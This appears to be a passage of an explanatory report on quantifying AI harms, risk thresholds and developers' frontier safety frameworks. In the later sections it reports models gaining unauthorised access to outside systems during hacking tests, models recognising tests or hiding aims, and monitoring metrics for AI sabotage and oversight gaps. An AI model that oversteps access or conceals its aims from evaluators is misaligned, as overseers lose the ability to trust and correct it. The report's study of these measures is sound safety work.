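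An average severity score can also describe none of the cases behind it. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that read both images and text, rates requests from 0 to 10. Scores of 1 to 3 mean minor, reversible harm, 4 to 6 mean irreversible but non-lethal harm, and 7 to 10 mean death or catastrophe. A request scored 2 and another scored 8 average 5, which means an irreversible injury that neither would cause. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) asks its judges to rate severity to one decimal place, from "not severe" to "extremely severe", but it is hard to see how a 3.7 would differ from a 3.8.

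Some scales mix severity with likelihood. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades the harmfulness of replies as negligible, low, moderate or high. A reply is "high" if its worst-case severity is high, and "negligible" if harm is extremely unlikely. A reply with a tiny chance of causing mass deaths therefore fits both descriptions. A developer who multiplied such a grade by the probability of harm would count likelihood twice.

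### Why risk matrices misrank

A *risk matrix* is a grid on which an organisation scores each risk for likelihood and severity, often from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two scores. The problem with this method is easiest to see on a scale whose levels have numbers attached. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks over three rounds, in which they could read each other's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. The study's severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

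| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2 Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
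| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Saeri and colleagues did not multiply scores. They asked each expert to spread probability over the five levels. But suppose a government put two invented risks into a matrix with this severity scale:

| Risk | Likelihood per year | Deaths if it happens | Matrix score | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
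| X | 50% (level 4) | 50 (level 3) | 4 × 3 = 12 | 25 |
| Y | 5% (level 2) | 500,000 (level 4) | 2 × 4 = 8 | 25,000 |

The matrix ranks X above Y, although Y has a thousand times as many expected deaths. A severity score of 4 is only a third larger than a score of 3, while the harms behind the two scores differ by a factor of 10,000. If each level were ten times the previous one, adding the scores would work better than multiplying them, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. But X would still lead here, by 7 to 6. Level 4 covers everything from about a hundred deaths to a million, and no calculation using only the scores can distinguish harms within that range. Where estimates of deaths exist, the government should multiply those by their probabilities instead.

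### Money

Money gives different harms a common unit. To value a death, economists estimate how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That $10 million is the *value of a statistical life*, and US regulators use values of roughly this size.

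At that price, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, 100 times the $100 billion loss that the experts' scale puts on the same level. The scale also puts election interference on the same level as a $10,000 loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors on a level may not be equivalent. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) explicitly equates numbers of deaths, dollars of damage and lost jobs on each of its six levels. It sets the number of deaths at each level using a mathematical sequence, adjusted to give practical sizes, and then converts those numbers into dollars and jobs. This is convenient, but the sequence isn't evidence of how people would weigh a death against a lost job.

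Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, object that it inflates the priorities of the rich, who can pay more to avoid the same harm. Court awards avoid part of this problem but depend on local law. California pays $140 for each day of wrongful imprisonment, while Missouri pays $50. A developer who used these sums to value a sentencing algorithm's mistakes would rate the same mistake nearly three times as bad in California as in Missouri. Hoffmann and Frase also point out that money measures tangible harms, such as a damaged car, much better than intangible ones, such as a loss of trust.

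### Years of healthy life

Health economists multiply years of life by their quality, where 0 is death and 1 is perfect health. Ten years at 0.8 count as eight *quality-adjusted life years*. In the chatbot example, a day of nausea at half the usual quality is a loss of half a healthy day. To outrank A, B must be more than 200 times as bad, a loss of more than 100 healthy days. If liver damage halves a child's quality of life for a year, the loss is about 183 days and B ranks first. If the child recovers after three months, the loss is about 46 days and A ranks first.

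The method makes the judgement easier to check, because doctors know something about recovery times. In 2023, Jenkins and Nericcio knew of no AI assessment that used it. They point out that it ignores how harm is distributed, so one person who loses 100 healthy days counts the same as 100 people who lose one each. It also fits poorly where the main harm is not to health, as with a sentencing algorithm.

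*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the choice between measuring harm in lives and in quality of life can also change how much risk people accept. If a companion chatbot lowered the quality of life of 10 million users by 0.001 for a year, on a scale where 1 is full health, they would lose a total of 10,000 healthy years with no deaths.

### Rankings by affected people

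People often find it easier to say which of two harms is worse than to put a number on either. A *Bradley–Terry model* turns many such comparisons into a scale. It gives each harm a value *v* so that:

probability that a rater judges harm *i* worse than harm *j* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ))

If 90% of raters judge liver damage worse than nausea, the two values differ by about 2.2, or by about 4.6 if 99% do. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) fits this model to language models' own comparisons of harms, and the fitted order matches 98% of those comparisons. This shows that the language models were consistent, but not that they were right about severity.

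The gaps between values measure how much raters agree, so they cannot replace severity in the expected-harm formula. Nearly everyone would judge a broken finger worse than a bruise, and death worse than a broken finger, so the two gaps could be about equal even though the second difference in severity is much larger. The values also average zero, so some harms would have negative severity. To get the ratio the formula needs, a researcher would have to ask how many nights of nausea are as bad as one case of liver damage, which is a much harder question.

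*CAPSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for robots and similar agents, uses comparisons only to check its severity scores. Two language models scored hazards from 1 to 10. People then ranked the two hazards in each of 30 pairs, and agreed with the models' order in 28. The hazards in each pair came from different severity levels, which made the task easier.

Neither study asked the people the harms would affect, whose answers could be quite different. Jenkins and Nericcio cite research in which people in severe poverty named powerlessness, shame and humiliation as their chief concerns, ahead of physical pain. A scale that measures harm in deaths and dollars leaves these out. But affected people cannot rank a harm they haven't noticed, such as a false belief that a chatbot has confirmed.

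### Choosing the weights

Many evaluations simply choose weights for severity. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, counting a mild error as 1, a moderate one as 8 and a severe one as 24. *HALF* (2025), a fairness evaluation, gives applications with mild, moderate and severe potential for harm weights of 1, 2 and 3. The invented example below applies both sets of weights to the same errors.

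| | Mild errors | Severe errors | Total with weights 1 and 3 | Total with weights 1 and 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 20 | 1 | 23 | 44 |
| System Q | 5 | 3 | 14 | 77 |

P is worse under the first set of weights and Q under the second. Wu and colleagues chose weights that kept their ranking of models stable. This makes the ranking more dependable, but it doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. A developer could instead report the break-even point. Q is worse if a severe error is more than 7.5 times as bad as a mild one, and two people who disagree about the exact ratio may well agree on whether it is above 7.5.

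The weights must also cover what a system fails to do. In this study, individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions such as a missing test or referral made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. A severity scale that scored every refusal as zero would therefore rank doing nothing as the safest option, even though it risked severe harm more often than any of the models did.

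### Lorenz zonoids

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, published in September 2026, tries to prioritize harms using only ordinal ratings. It builds on the *Lorenz curve*, which economists use to study inequality. To draw the curve, they sort people from poorest to richest and plot the cumulative share of people against their cumulative share of income. If five people earn 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, the poorest 40% earn 3 of the 19 units, or 16%. Equal incomes would give a straight diagonal line. The *Gini index* is twice the area between that line and the curve. It is 0.32 in this example, zero when everyone earns the same, and close to one when a single person in a large population earns everything.

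The observations must be in a single order to draw the curve, but such an order may not exist when each observation has two numbers. In the paper's example of (1,4), (2,3), (4,5), (5,8) and (7,9), the first pair is lowest on the first number and the second pair is lowest on the second. The method therefore considers every possible group of observations, 32 in this example, and plots each group's share of the observations, of the first total and of the second total. For the group containing the first two pairs, these shares are 40%, 16% and 24%. The solid shape that encloses all the points is the *Lorenz zonoid*. It is a line if all the pairs are equal and gets fatter as the totals become more concentrated. Two extensions of the Gini index measure this concentration, one using distances between observations and the other using volumes.

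The data come from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates 1,498 incidents from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm. Each type has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description, for a total of 44,940 ratings. For each type of harm, the researchers counted the incidents at each level from 1 to 5, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm, and calculated the indices from those counts. They also calculated AIH, a simpler measure from *AI Harmonics* (2025) that rises as incidents are rated more severe.

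| Type of harm | AIH, direct harm | Distance index | Volume index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.499 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 0.370 | 0.525 |
| Privacy | 0.311 | 0.378 | 0.537 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 0.391 | 0.542 |
| Differential treatment | 0.305 | 0.387 | 0.554 |
| Democracy | 0.274 | 0.420 | 0.600 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 | 0.626 |
| Property | 0.260 | 0.450 | 0.643 |
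| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 0.459 | 0.656 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.461 | 0.658 |

The volume index exactly reverses the order of the first column, and the distance index reverses it except for one neighbouring pair. Both indices measure how unevenly the incidents are spread over the levels, regardless of which levels have the most, so swapping the counts for levels 1 and 5 would change neither index. If every incident had the same level, the distance index would be 0.8 ÷ √3, or about 0.462. Environmental harm scores 0.461 because nearly every incident has the same low rating for it. That rating often seems to mean little or no harm of that kind. For example, an incident that injured airplane passengers has a 4 for physical harm and a 1 for malicious content.

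The paper cautions that high values do not indicate greater severity and recommends reading them alongside AIH. It also suggests that the types of harm with the highest values "may warrant closer examination". A developer who prioritized those types would start with harms that these incidents hardly ever involved.

AIH is the better guide, but it still assumes equal steps between levels. As the paper describes it, the measure equals (average rating + 0.5) ÷ 6, so malicious content's 0.359 corresponds to an average rating of about 1.65, and environmental harm's 0.250 to about 1.

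Neither calculation measures how harm is distributed among people. *AI Harmonics* recorded how often each group of stakeholders suffered each type of harm, but the MIT data have no severity ratings by group. A Lorenz curve of harm would show whether a few people bear most of it, but it would need data on individuals.

### The case against a single score

Jenkins and Nericcio doubt that all values reduce to one. If values don't reduce to one, no exchange rate between privacy and physical pain is correct, and a total that adds them has no clear meaning. They also think a single value is easier to game, so they propose a scorecard with several measures for each relevant part of a good life, such as bodily health.

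A developer can do something similar by setting a separate limit for each harm, so that fewer privacy leaks can never offset more wrong doses. This works as long as some version of the product meets every limit. If two versions do, and each is better on a different harm, the limits don't determine which one to use, and whoever decides has to make the trade-off that the limits were meant to avoid.

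A total can help with that choice if the separate figures are shown with it. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) recommends showing how much each metric contributed to a summary score. It adds that one summary may not suit everyone, since a regulator wants to know whether a model meets the rules and its business owner wants to know how it affects revenue.

Averages also hide who suffers. In the invented example below, an update improves the chatbot in English and makes it worse in other languages.

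| Users | Conversations | Harm per 100,000, before | Harm per 100,000, after | Total harm, before | Total harm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 90,000 | 100 | 60 | 90 | 54 |
| Others | 10,000 | 100 | 300 | 10 | 30 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 100 | 84 | 100 | 84 |

The overall score improves by 16% while harm to the smaller group triples. Scoring each group separately reveals this if the sample is large enough. A group that makes up 2% of 2,000 checked answers has only 40, and even if none of those contain errors, the group's error rate could still be about 7%. The breakdown also has to include people who never use the product. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged these people, along with users, to be the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks.

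The same approach works for types of harm. In Doshi's study, medical and general models had nearly the same average scores, but two of the three medical models mentioned high-risk medicines less often than their general counterparts and made more severe overconfident claims.

A third objection concerns *heavy tails*, which occur when a few events account for most of the total harm. Suppose 999 incidents in 1,000 cost $1,000 each and one costs $100 million. The true mean is about $101,000, but a sample of 100 incidents has a 90% chance of missing the large one, which would make the sample mean $1,000. In more extreme cases the mean may not exist. If the chance that a harm exceeds a given size is inversely proportional to that size, harms of 10 to 100 deaths add as much to the mean as harms of 100 to 1,000 deaths, and so on without end. The world's population limits the number of deaths, but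 the largest and least-studied events still account for much of the mean.

Developers can therefore report *tail measures* beside the mean, such as the average of the worst 1% of cases or the probability of exceeding a given level of harm. The average of the worst 1% is hardly more stable than the mean, since with 1,000 recorded incidents it is based on only ten. The probability doesn't depend on the size of the largest event, but for harms that have never occurred it has to come from judgement. Experts in a study by Saeri and colleagues gave "dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers, the same average severity of 3.49 out of 5, but put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for the second. The confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers say the percentages summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated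 frequencies.

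## Indicators and thresholds for catastrophic harm

Counting attacks would not warn developers that a model could help a terrorist group release a dangerous virus, because the count would stay at zero until the first attack. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300 years without an attack to show that attacks happen less than once a century, but developers replace their models every few months. For harms of this size, they therefore track what a model can do, as a key risk indicator (KRI), and how well its safeguards work, as a key control indicator (KCI). To interpret either measure, they also have to estimate how a capability would lead to a disaster.

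### From a risk tolerance to paired thresholds

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, from the nonprofit SaferAI, explains how to derive thresholds for both indicators. The developer begins with a risk tolerance. If severity is hard to quantify, the tolerance can be a scenario with a probability, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Ideally, regulators would set the tolerance, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. When the framework appeared, no AI developer had set an explicit tolerance of this kind.

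The next stage is a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm, with a probability for each step. Nuclear engineers build such models from event trees, which trace a fault to its consequences, and fault trees, which trace an accident back to its possible causes.

Suppose that 50 groups a year make a serious attempt at an attack, and that an unprotected model makes each attempt 2 percentage points likelier to succeed. The model then adds one successful attack a year. If the tolerance is 0.01 extra attacks a year, or one a century, the safeguards must deny the model's help to 99% of the groups:

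required share stopped = 1 − tolerance ÷ (attempts × added chance of success) = 1 − 0.01 ÷ (50 × 0.02) = 99%

If the next model adds 4 points instead of 2, the requirement rises to 99.5%, which halves the number of groups that get through.

| Added chance of success (invented figures) | Share of groups stopped | Extra attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | None | 1 |
| 2 points | 95% | 0.05 |
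| 2 points | 99% | 0.01 |
| 4 points | 99% | 0.02 |
| 4 points | 99.5% | 0.01 |
| 0.4 points | 95% | 0.01 |

Any two of the columns determine the third, a dependence the framework calls the "three-way relationship" between capability, safeguards and tolerance. The last row shows the most realistic way to use it. Few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so a developer often has to take their strength as given and work out how capable a model it can allow. Under the framework, a developer that cannot meet the required KCI threshold must put development on hold until it can.

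Nobody can observe the added chance of success directly, so a test score has to serve as a proxy. The framework suggests a Delphi survey, in which experts revise their estimates after reading each other's reasons. They might decide which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to make a criminal group 10 percentage points more likely to get malware into an S&P 500 company. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, this set of tasks would be tied to a stated increase in real-world risk.

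In the invented example, the experts might judge that a model adds 2 points if it completes 40% of the tasks and 4 points if it completes 60%. The developer could then pair a score of 40% with safeguards that stop 99% of groups, and a score of 60% with safeguards that stop 99.5%. But a model that scores 59% would add almost 4 points, so the developer needs the stronger safeguards before the score reaches 60%.

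The risk model can also omit a route to harm. For example, a developer might test what a model learned in training but overlook what it can learn from long documents that a user supplies. The framework therefore includes open-ended testing, in which experts look for new routes to harm, and a revision of the risk model if they find one.

### What the safeguard figure has to cover

A filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests can still fail to stop most of the groups that send them, because each group can try many times. If a group sends 100 requests, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the group has a 63% chance of receiving at least one answer. To stop 99% of such groups, the filter would have to block about 99.99% of requests. In practice, attempts are not independent, because a group that finds a trick that works can reuse it or publish it, and all the groups may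 then get through in the same year.

Testing the figure is expensive. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300 realistic mock attacks, all unsuccessful, to show that its safeguards stop 99% of groups, and about 600 to show that they stop 99.5%.

The figure must also count traffic that never reaches the filter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are probably less likely than strangers to plan an attack, but a test of the classifiers would have given the same score throughout that period, because they worked wherever Anthropic had switched them on. In the invented example, if 2% of the groups found an unfiltered route, the safeguards would stop only about 97% of all groups,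 and the model would add three times as many attacks as the tolerance allows. A developer therefore needs a second KCI for the share of traffic that the filter examines.

### What developers' frameworks contain

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, compared how developers' published safety frameworks set a risk tolerance and turned it into indicators. The table covers the versions the institute examined.

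| Developer | Capability threshold | Safeguard tied to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two levels for weapons of mass destruction and two for AI research, mostly in words | Protection against "persistent attempts to misuse" the model, with no pass mark |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" levels, mostly in words | Safeguards at High, a halt to development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels", in words | A recommended level of security for each misuse threshold |
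| Meta | Moderate, high or critical, by how far the model enables a threat scenario | No KCI |
| xAI | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions; is dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a test called MASK | None tied to the thresholds |

The institute found no published framework for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

It described Anthropic's indicators as mostly qualitative and not directly measurable. Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons. There was no number equivalent to either the 2 points or the 99% in the worked example.

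xAI did have numbers, but the institute found no link between them and any threat scenario. The limit of 1 in 20 measures how often the model refuses, so it works more like a KCI than a KRI. Without a risk model, nobody can tell whether a model that meets it would add one attack a century or one a month.

Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. In February 2026, the company released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which dropped the unilateral commitment to pause (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026) relies heavily on periodic risk reports and includes rules for outside reviews of them.

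The thresholds have changed too. In April Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further updates to that threshold and to the one for novel biological and chemical weapons. These updates may be improvements, but a company that wants to compare its models over time must also assess the old models against the new definitions.

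OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has changed less, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the framework, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open new ones. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, has one threshold for models that speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates and another for models that can do all the work of an AI research team. It also has two exploratory levels for a model's ability to reason its way around human control. The lower level requires automated monitoring, but the company had not settled on a safeguard for the higher level.

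### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

When a threshold is stated in words, someone has to judge whether a model has reached it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on experts' assessments and several days of test results.

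"Cannot rule out" is a demanding standard because the developer has to act unless it can show that the capability is absent. This will cause some false alarms, which may delay harmless models. But if the developer waited for proof that the capability was present, someone might use the model in an attack first.

The standard becomes harder to meet as models become too capable for the tests to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Based partly on other evidence that Anthropic had shared, METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report of that name, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research are saturated: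 models now score near the maximum. A saturated test cannot distinguish a model slightly above a threshold from one far above it.

Developers then have to rely on softer evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A small survey would be weak evidence even without the other faults. If 20 randomly chosen employees answered and none thought a model could replace a colleague, up to 14% of all staff might still think so.

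METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence beyond what was in the report, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating research in any key field. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

### Metrics for the automation of AI research

AI systems that do AI research could bring dangerous capabilities sooner and leave fewer people who understand the work well enough to check it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking this. Its central idea is the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Capability benchmarks measure neither quantity. The table shows six of the metrics.

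| Metric | What a company would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | Share of sabotage attempts that its monitoring catches when it instructs a model to try | Does not show whether a model would try without instructions |
| Staff views | How much faster researchers think AI makes them | People misjudge their own productivity |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI proposed, analysed or effectively made a decision, such as launching a training run | Staff may understate AI's role |
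| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research and on checking AI's work | Hours do not measure how well people check |
| Oversight effectiveness retrospectives | Share of AI-produced work with defects, by the amount of review it received | Some defects never come to light |
| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts by AI to undermine research or hide misbehaviour | A model may evade detection |

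Only the companies can collect most of these data. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies first record AI's role in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and which actions AI systems may take without approval. Governments could set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Confidential reporting would suit subversion incidents, which companies have good reason to keep private. Outsiders can use public sources to estimate how many researchers a company employs and how it uses its computing power, but they cannot see its defects or incidents.

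The retrospectives come closest to measuring the oversight gap, though they are among the hardest metrics to collect. Suppose a company examines 1,000 code changes written by AI. Staff reviewed 400 of them, and 12 of those (3%) later proved defective, compared with 30 (5%) of the 600 that nobody reviewed. Review seems to prevent two defects in every 100 changes. If staff chose the riskiest changes to review, the true effect is larger. The company could estimate the true effect by randomly choosing which low-stakes changes to review. It also has to look equally hard for defects in both groups, because looking less would lower the measured rate.

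Incidents can be hard to count, as Anthropic's experience illustrates. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three cases in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth case. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as severe.

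Dividing four by 481 million would give a meaninglessly low rate, because most of those transcripts could not have produced this kind of incident. The right denominator is the number of test runs with internet access. It is also debatable whether these were subversion incidents, because the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, and a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Chan and colleagues recommend recording why each incident occurred, including how far the system seemed to be pursuing a goal and how far it had misunderstood its instructions.

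### A threshold of two and an estimate of about two

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is numerical, but it was still not easy to apply. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews. The table gives its main estimates, as reported in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Every row except the last compares recent progress with an earlier period.

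| Evidence | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| One of Anthropic's leading indicators, as METR calculated it | 1.97 times |
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
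| Staff's view of their own work, from informal polls | About 12 times |

The last row is a reason to be cautious about staff surveys, because personal productivity can rise much faster than the company's progress. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days still has to wait for the training run, and the experiment may not produce a useful result.

Even with a precise estimate of total progress, evaluators would still need to determine how much of the increase came from AI. METR subjectively estimates that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. If progress had doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.8, which is below a threshold that requires AI alone to double progress.

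In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed low catastrophic risk, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR also suggested that calling the speed-up roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

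When the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, a threshold of 2 does not by itself determine whether a company should act. The company could decide in advance to act once it can no longer rule out a doubling, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber capabilities. It could also begin preparing at a lower value, such as 1.5, so that a late or mistaken estimate does less damage.

### What outside reviewers can check

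METR has also reviewed Anthropic's case on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

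In terms of paired thresholds, the case for safety rests mainly on the key risk indicator (KRI), so it will weaken as models improve unless the safeguards and the evidence about them also improve.

The doubt about detection matters because a method that seldom detects high risk will usually report low risk even when the risk is high. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that the risk is low, and the method reports "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. After a report of "low", the reader should be only about 86% confident. In March, METR (2026) warned that Anthropic's alignment tests of an earlier model might be less sensitive than they appeared because models can recognise tests. Anthropic's August report lists the same possibility among its limitations, and adds that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes.

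Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. Even with this limited access, METR came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report. Someone who read only that version would have had too much confidence in a KCI.

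METR had much more access for the November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

More access can make the risk look smaller. METR concluded that the risk was very low because of evidence from outside the February report. An outside request can also improve the data before any reviewer sees them, as when Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing transcripts for METR. Comparing companies would require similar access at each. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot of this kind at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

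### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Critics often object that quantified estimates of catastrophe make guesses look like measurements. There are few or no past events to learn from, attackers adapt to safeguards, and each new model may create new routes to harm. The earlier example looks exact only because it uses one invented value for each input. The table below varies two of those inputs and keeps the tolerance at 0.01 extra attacks a year.

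| Invented figures | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 10 | 50 | 250 |
| Added chance of success | 0.5 points | 2 points | 8 points |
| Extra attacks per year without safeguards | 0.05 | 1 | 20 |
| Share of groups that safeguards must stop | 80% | 99% | 99.95% |

The number of extra attacks varies by a factor of 400. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but the requirement would still be very uncertain. METR's researchers had months of access to internal data about something that was already happening, and they could not rule out either 1.3 or 3. Experts who estimate how many groups will attempt an attack have much less evidence.

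Thresholds in words depend on the same guesses as numerical ones but make them harder to see. Two people may agree that a model gives attackers no "significant" help when one means 0.1 points and the other means 2 points. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* argues that developers that do not state a risk tolerance still choose one implicitly when they choose their safeguards. Under the middle assumptions, a company that releases the model from the example with safeguards that stop 95% of groups has accepted 0.05 extra attacks a year, even if it has not calculated that figure.

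Verbal estimates of likelihood are also hard to combine. Anthropic's August report concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, two that use "unlikely" and two that use "somewhat unlikely". Four moderately strong arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if no single problem, such as a model hiding its aims during tests, would defeat them all. If Anthropic put probabilities on the claims, it would have to say how much the arguments overlap.

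The reply is a convincing reason to write the estimates down, but it does not make them accurate. An estimate of 0.009 is too uncertain to show that a risk is below a tolerance of 0.01. The calculation is more useful for finding which guess matters most and whether research could improve it. For instance, a developer can run experiments on how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, but has little hope of measuring how many groups will attempt it.

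Because of this uncertainty, thresholds also need a safety margin. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to apply safety margins to their risk thresholds, to allow for uncertainty and safeguard failures. In the example, a developer might demand safeguards that stop 99.9% of groups instead of 99%. On the middle assumptions, this would cut the extra attacks to a tenth of the number the developer had decided to accept. On the high assumptions, there would still be 0.02 a year, twice the accepted number.

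## How metrics lead to safety decisions

A threshold protects nobody until someone compares a measurement with it and acts on the result. Safety managers therefore treat measurement as one step in a loop:

1. Set a goal, such as no more than 0.5% of dose answers wrong.
2. Measure the current rate.
3. Compare it with a threshold.
4. Act if the rate has crossed the threshold.
5. Check that the action worked, and change the goal, the metric or the threshold if necessary.

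The last step, checking whether a correction worked, is easy to get wrong because error counts vary by chance. Suppose 0.3% of the dose chatbot's answers are wrong, so a weekly sample of 2,000 contains six errors on average. Chance alone will occasionally produce a week with 11 or more. These bad weeks average about 12 errors, and the weeks after them average six. If the team changes the model after every bad week, the changes will seem to halve the errors on average, even if they do nothing. To find out whether a correction worked, the team should test the old and new versions on the same fresh set of questions.

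### How aviation sets alert levels

Airlines and airports track *safety performance indicators*, usually as rates, such as the number of aircraft that run off the runway per million flights. An indicator can have a target and an alert level. If the rate is 100 per million and the goal is to halve it in four years, the targets for the first three years might be 78, 64 and 55. Missing a target means progress is too slow. If the rate crosses an alert level, it has changed more than usual and somebody has to investigate, but this doesn't prove that flying has become more dangerous.

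*Alert levels calculation*, guidance from the UN's civil aviation agency (ICAO), calculates alert levels from an indicator's past values. The analyst takes their average and adds one, two or three standard deviations (a measure of how widely the values spread). In ICAO's example, the rates in four successive years are 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the alert levels for the next year are 3.5, 4 and 4.5.

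The lowest alert level in this example equals the rate in two of the four years used to set it, so an ordinary year could reach it. Four values are also too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. If the rates follow a bell curve, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.2, which would put the highest alert level between about 4 and 9.5.

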